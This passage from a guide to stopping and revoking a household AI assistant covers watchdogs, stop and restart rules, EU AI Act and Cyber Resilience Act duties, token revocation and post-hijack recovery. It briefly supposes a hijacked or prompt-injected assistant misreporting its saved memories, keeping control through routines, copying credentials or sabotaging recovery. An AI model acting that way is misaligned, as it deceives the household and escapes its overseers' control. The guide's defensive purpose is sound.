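| Four | 32 years |

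Real failures cluster, so these intervals are too optimistic. A router that takes two minutes to restart would trip all three settings. The household could allow the heater five minutes, because at two kilowatts this adds only about 0.17 kilowatt-hours of heat. A robot near a child needs to react within a fraction of a second, so it will stop more often over trivial faults, and its designers have to make those stops gentle.

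A false stop could endanger someone frail who relies on the heater on a cold night. The heater could fall back to a low temperature controlled by its own thermostat instead of turning off completely. The signals should also come from the hub in the house, not from a cloud service, so that an internet fault doesn't leave the room cold.

A watchdog can detect lost contact with the hub, but not a bad decision by the assistant. If injected text has led the assistant to start the heater, the hub is still working and sending its signals, so the watchdog does nothing. The two-hour limit on each run eventually turns the heater off.

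### Who may stop, and who may restart

Anyone in the house should be able to stop a moving device. Martin may be standing under the garage door, so stopping it shouldn't require his fingerprint. OpenClaw is stricter and lets only authorized people cancel work, which makes sense in a shared chat where one user could disrupt another's job. At home, everyone can have access to the physical controls, while only adults can cancel the assistant's other work remotely.

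Changing what the assistant does needs more care than stopping it. By default, OpenClaw lets a second person add a message to a job that someone else started, and the job keeps the first person's permissions. If Martin wrote "Stop that and open the garage" while the assistant was working for Ruth, the assistant could use her permissions to open it. The hub should accept "stop" from anyone but treat "open the garage" as a new request from Martin.

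The wall dial, the door handle and the garage's manual release should work whatever the assistant is doing, and the assistant must not undo a manual change soon afterwards. If Ruth turns the heater off by hand, the hub can refuse the assistant's commands to that heater for the next hour, or until an adult lifts the block. HearthNet leaves conflicts between commands to its root agent. In a demonstration, a scheduled routine would have dimmed lights that the user had recently asked for, but the agent kept the user's setting. The agent handled all five test conflicts correctly, but a fixed rule is safer for a heater.

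Restarting should be harder than stopping. Releasing the stop button should make the system ready again without starting anything. The hub should then show an adult what it cancelled and let them choose what to run again, with new approvals where needed. Someone should also look at the garage door before it moves. OpenClaw follows part of this approach by showing messages from its own apps that were still waiting as interrupted after a restart, so the user has to resend them.

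If anyone can stop the assistant, an attacker can too. Someone could shout "stop" through the letterbox every few minutes or jam the Wi-Fi until the watchdogs trip. These are *denial-of-service* attacks, which make a system unusable without taking control of it. The safe states limit what the attacker gains, because a stop never unlocks the door, disarms the alarm or turns off a camera that an adult has left on. Frost protection prevents the worst result of repeatedly stopping the heater in January. After several spoken stops, the hub can alert the adults and let them turn off spoken stops for a while, but it should never ignore the physical button.

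Speech not meant for the assistant also causes false stops. People rarely type "Do not do that" to an agent, but Daniel may say it to Ella several times a day. A spoken stop could therefore require the wake word, while the button remains the quickest option in an emergency. A household might accept a few unnecessary stops from loosely matched words, since restarting a lamp routine takes seconds and a missed stop can have much worse consequences.

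### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to intervene or interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*).

The clause doesn't set a maximum delay or define a safe state for particular devices. The procedure has to halt the system, so a chat message that the model may not follow would be a weak way to comply. Cutting the power might not comply either if the robot then drops a pan of soup on somebody.

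These duties haven't started yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. It gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses, and medical devices and machinery as examples of products with their own safety laws.

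An assistant that dims lamps and sends messages for a family doesn't obviously fit either group. A home robot might count as machinery. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that a provisional deal in May 2026 exempted AI in machinery from having to follow both the AI Act and the separate machinery rules. Whether Article 14 will apply directly to such a robot depends on the details of the final law, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a robot sold in 2028 will have the stop function the article describes. Ruth and Daniel can test their own assistant's stop function by starting a harmless task, such as a lamp routine with several steps, pressing stop halfway through, and timing how long the last lamp takes to respond.

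## How is an assistant's access taken back?

After a serious fault, the household has to both stop the assistant and revoke its access. A stopped assistant still has working credentials, and revoking them doesn't recall a message it has already passed to the mail service. The household should stop the assistant first, because that takes a second, while finding every credential can take an hour.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

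When Ruth links the assistant to her lock account, the authorisation server usually issues a *refresh token* along with the access token. The access token might work for only an hour, after which the assistant sends the server the refresh token to get a new access token. A refresh token can last for months, which saves Ruth from logging in every hour. If she cancels only the access token, the assistant may be able to get another with the refresh token.

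*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out a standard way to cancel an access token or a refresh token. The app sends the token to the authorisation server, which checks that it belongs to that app and cancels it. The standard requires servers to be able to cancel refresh tokens, but only recommends that they be able to cancel access tokens. When a server that can cancel both cancels a refresh token, it should also cancel every access token based on the same permission. Cancelling an access token, however, may leave the refresh token working.

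Lodderstedt and colleagues designed this standard for users who log out or uninstall an app, and they write that it isn't generally meant to counter token theft. The app itself sends the revocation request, so Ruth can't rely on this method if an attacker controls the app. She should log in to the lock maker's website from her own phone and remove the assistant from the list of connected apps. The server also reports success even if the token it received was never valid, so a program that sends the wrong token by mistake gets the same reply as one that sends the right token.

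Cancelling a token at the authorisation server doesn't always stop the service that carries out the commands from accepting it. A *self-contained* token includes its own permissions, expiry time and signature, so the lock maker's service can check it without contacting another computer. But that check can't show that Ruth has cancelled it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes an online check, in which the service sends the token to the authorisation server, which reports whether it is active. To reduce traffic, the service may store and reuse the reply, but a cancelled token then keeps working until the service checks again. Richer says highly sensitive systems can turn off this storage, which would make sense for a front door.

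Services can also tell each other about a revocation when it happens. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard messages for this. One message reports that a session has ended, and another reports a change in the risk level of a user or device. A third reports that someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential, such as a PIN, passkey or certificate. If the company that manages Ruth's login detected a break-in, it could alert the lock maker, which could then demand a new login.

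The message cancels access only if the receiving service acts on it. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) lists the minimum features that services need to exchange these messages, but it doesn't require each service to support every use. Ruth can't assume that her lock maker supports any of them.

### How long access survives revocation

The *exposure window* is the time between revoking a credential and the moment it stops working. Let L be the credential's remaining lifetime, and D the delay before the component that checks it gets word of the revocation. Then

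exposure window = min(L, D)

| Credential | L | D | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token with 60 minutes left | 60 minutes | No word ever arrives | 60 minutes |
| Token that the service checks online at every command | 60 minutes | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Door code in an offline lock, with no end date | Unlimited | Until the lock next connects | 46 hours in the example below |

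With the self-contained token, an attacker has an hour to unlock the door. If the authorisation server issues tokens that last five minutes, the attacker has at most five minutes, and two and a half on average if Ruth revokes at a random moment. But the assistant then needs 288 tokens a day instead of 24, and it loses access within five minutes if the authorisation server fails. A message from another service can reduce D instead. One of Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's sample messages comes 168 seconds after the revocation. A similar delay would cut the hour to less than three minutes.

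With online checks, revoked access stops working almost immediately, though some of the authorisation server's computers may get the update later than others. If the lock maker's service stores each reply for a minute, revoked access can keep working for up to a minute. If the service can't reach the authorisation server, it should refuse the door command, since the family can still use a key or the keypad.

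The offline lock takes the longest to cut off access. Suppose Daniel forgot to set an end date for Martin's door code and deletes the code in the app at 10 am on Saturday. The bridge that connects the lock to the internet came unplugged on Friday, and nobody notices until 8 am on Monday. The app may show the code as deleted, but the code opens the door for another 46 hours. With an end date of noon on Sunday, the code would have stopped working after 26 hours, as long as the lock's clock was right. If the lock allows it, Daniel can avoid the delay by deleting the code at the door, over Bluetooth or on the keypad.

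All these windows start when somebody revokes the credential. If an attacker has had a token for three weeks before Ruth notices, cutting the delay after revocation from an hour to a second makes little difference.

### A revocable token in Home Assistant

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* comes closest to a home test of revocation, but it tested other parts of the design. An authorised user can cancel the agent's temporary token in the hub's settings before it expires. The token was meant to simulate a privileged user's access, but the researchers gave the agent no tools for the operating system or network settings. They wrote their own tools, which send commands to the hub more directly, because they found Home Assistant's standard interface for language models too limited.

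The researchers then asked the agent for information from the restricted parts of the system, and it tried but failed to get it with the tools it had. This supports limiting tools, though the researchers don't report the number of attempts. They report no trial in which someone cancelled the token while the agent was working, so the study doesn't show how quickly the hub would have refused its commands or what would have happened to a task in progress. They also report no tests of prompt injection, although they mention it as a reason for the limits.

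The agent could write working automations, which are routines that the hub runs by itself. If Ruth saves one on the hub, cancelling the agent's token probably won't remove it, because the hub doesn't need that token to run it. A hijacked assistant could therefore keep some control after losing its access, for example through a routine that opens a window every night.

The study also gives a reason not to put an assistant in charge of the recovery. The researchers tested six models on 25 problems, such as cloud outages and faulty updates. They scored each answer with F1, which falls when a model leaves out correct commands or adds wrong ones. The best average was 48.6 per cent, plus or minus 10 points. Newer models may do better, but a hijacked one could sabotage the work.

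### What the household has to withdraw

When Martin goes home, Ruth and Daniel need to withdraw only the access they gave him. If an attacker has hijacked the assistant, Ruth and Daniel have to assume that the attacker has copied every credential the assistant could read.

| Item | When Martin leaves | When someone has hijacked the assistant | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account links | Remove him from the home and unlink any account he added | Unlink the assistant on each provider's website | The assistant can't read a new calendar entry |
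| Tool-server tokens | Cancel those of any chat app he connected | Cancel all of them | The app asks for a new login |
| Hub tokens | End the sessions on his phone and laptop | Cancel every token the assistant used | The old app can't switch on a lamp |
| Device certificates | Remove his phone if it controls devices directly | Remove the assistant's controller from each device | The old controller can't switch on a lamp |
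| PINs | Delete his door code | Change every code the assistant has handled | The old code fails at the door |
| Voice profiles | Delete his | Delete any that nobody recognises | His voice gets only a guest's answers |
| Routines | Delete those made for his stay | Turn them all off and review each one | Nothing runs at the next scheduled time |
| Saved memories | Delete entries such as "Martin may come in" | Delete everything saved since the attack may have begun | The entries are gone from the settings page |
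| Helper agents | End any that worked for him | End them all and cancel their own tokens | The hub lists no active helper |

Martin may also have a metal key and the Wi-Fi password, which are easy to leave off a list of digital credentials. Daniel can do most of this in ten minutes, and he could ask Martin to try the old code on his way out.

A hijacked assistant calls for more speed and a stricter order:

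1. Press stop, then look at the door, the windows and the heater, and correct anything dangerous by hand.
2. Copy the logs to a place the assistant can't reach, since later steps may delete them.
3. On a phone or computer the assistant has never controlled, change the passwords for the hub, the lock maker's account and the email address that resets the other passwords.
4. Remove the account links, which should cancel the refresh tokens, and then cancel the remaining tool-server and hub tokens.
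5. End the helper agents and remove the assistant's controller from each device.
6. Change the PINs and delete unfamiliar voice profiles.
7. Turn off the routines and delete the suspect memories.
8. Run the tests, and repeat them once the longest-lasting access token has expired.
9. Reconnect one tool at a time with new credentials.

Daniel has to change the passwords and remove the account links before he deletes the door codes, because an attacker who can still add codes could replace each one as he deletes it. He also has to delete the assistant's memories before anyone reconnects the tools. Otherwise an instruction that an attacker planted in March could take effect again in April, with a new, valid token.

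A test can also pass while the old access still works. The old app may fail to switch on a lamp only because the lamp is unplugged, so Daniel should first check that he can switch it on from his own phone. He should check memories and helpers on the settings pages instead of asking the assistant, which may misreport them. Self-contained tokens may still work in the first round of tests even if he has done everything correctly, so the second round is important for checking them.

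### Finding and reversing what happened

After cutting off the assistant, the household needs to find out what the assistant changed. A log entry such as "heater changed" has too little detail for this. For each action, the hub should record the time, the user and the assistant, the request that led to it, the exact command, any approval, the result, and the device and its state before and after.

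The entry should also identify the token that authorised the command. Richer's standard has an optional field for a token's identifier, and recording that identifier would let Daniel find every command sent with a stolen token. The log must not contain the token itself, or anyone who reads the log could use it. As with NIST's principle for agents, the assistant should be able to add entries to the log but never change or delete them.

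The hub can then work backwards from the newest change. It compares the present state with the state that the assistant left, and restores the earlier value only if nobody has changed it since:

| Change by the hijacked assistant | State when Daniel checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Living-room target from 19 to 23 degrees | 23 degrees | Set it back to 19 |
| Guest-room target from 16 to 22 degrees | 18 degrees, because Ruth changed it | Leave it at 18 |
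| New door code | The code still works | Delete it |
| Front door unlocked | Unlocked | Lock it, after checking who is inside |
| Camera clip sent to an unknown number | The recipient has it | Show the adults what went out, and to whom |

Without the comparison in the second row, a general "undo" would reverse Ruth's decision along with the attacker's.

The last row has no remedy. Revoking an app's access stops it from fetching more footage, but doesn't delete the clips it has already downloaded. Ruth can ask the company to delete them, but she can't check that it has deleted every copy. If a sent message contained false information, she can send a correction.

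Sometimes the household can make disclosed information useless. If the assistant sent someone the door code, Daniel can change the code, but he can't change the family's faces in a video or Ruth's voice in a recording, which someone could use to clone her voice. A list of what the assistant sent helps him decide what to replace first.

### When removing someone puts a person in danger

Revoking access quickly can be the wrong aim when the person losing it is an abusive partner. If his login stops working, he will probably notice soon, guess who removed him, and conclude that his partner is preparing to leave. Havron, Freed and colleagues held technology consultations with survivors in New York City (*Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence*, 2019) and included safety planning because cutting off an abuser's access can make the abuse worse.

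Waiting is also risky, because he may be able to watch the hall camera or unlock the door until she revokes his access. Whether waiting or revoking is more dangerous depends on what he can do with the access and how he would react to losing it. She usually knows far more about how he is likely to react than any product designer does, and a domestic abuse specialist can help her plan.

If she decides to revoke his access, she may need to prepare on a device he has never used, because a shared hub or browser could reveal what she is doing. She should save evidence first if that is safe, since deleting an account or resetting the hub may erase the record of who unlocked the door. She may also want to wait until she is somewhere safe and then remove all his access at once. If she removed his access to the camera on Monday and changed the door code on Friday, he would have four days' warning.

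Product design affects how much people learn when their access is removed. In Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's format, a message can include who or what started a revocation and an explanation for the user. Both fields are optional, so a company could leave them out in homes, but in a household of two the missing name is easy to guess. Regular expiry might help more. If everyone's remote access ended every three months unless renewed, a lapse would look less like an accusation, though a controlling partner could still demand that the other person renew it.

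If one person is the home's only administrator, another may regain control by resetting each device to its factory state. But an administrator who still has physical access could use the same reset to shut the other person out.

Even after a peaceful separation, removing one login isn't enough. If Daniel moved out, he could still read the shared messaging account after Ruth cancelled his access to the hub. They would need separate accounts and would have to end every open session on the old one, because changing a password doesn't always log out phones that are already signed in.

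### What the EU will require of manufacturers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers connected hardware and software, including a manufacturer's cloud functions for controlling a smart-home device remotely. Smart locks must go through a stricter assessment than ordinary products because a fault could endanger people. The following requirements apply where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that they are relevant:

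| Subject | Requirement | Use when taking back access |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Protect the product from unauthorised access and report possible cases | Ruth may find out that an old login is still in use |
| Data removal | Let users permanently remove all data and settings, securely and easily | Daniel can clear a lock before he sells it |
| Reset | Make it possible to return the product to its original state | A new owner doesn't inherit old codes |
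| Records | Record relevant activity, such as access to data and changes to settings, with an opt-out for the user | The household can trace what an attacker did |
| Updates | Allow security updates, installed automatically by default where applicable | A lock with a known flaw doesn't stay open to attack |
| Instructions | Explain how to take the product out of use securely | Daniel knows what a reset leaves behind |

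The annex with these requirements sets no maximum time for a revocation to take effect. The rule on data removal covers all data and settings, so it doesn't clearly guarantee a way to remove one guest and keep everyone else. The opt-out from records protects privacy, but an abusive partner who controls the settings could use it to hide their actions.

Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The support period is supposed to reflect how long people can reasonably expect to use the product, which for a front-door lock may be much longer than five years. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later.

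Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027. A lock that reached the market before then has to meet them only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. Non-binding guidance from July 2026 explains what counts as a substantial modification, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

The reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and cover older products too. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw or that a severe security incident has occurred. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available; for a severe incident, it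 is due within a month.

The detailed technical standards are further behind. Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme* (2026) reports that the standards body ETSI completed 17 final drafts in August, including one for smart-home assistants. National bodies were due to finish commenting on the drafts between mid-September and mid-November. Manufacturers can't use a standard to claim presumed compliance until ETSI approves it and the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal.
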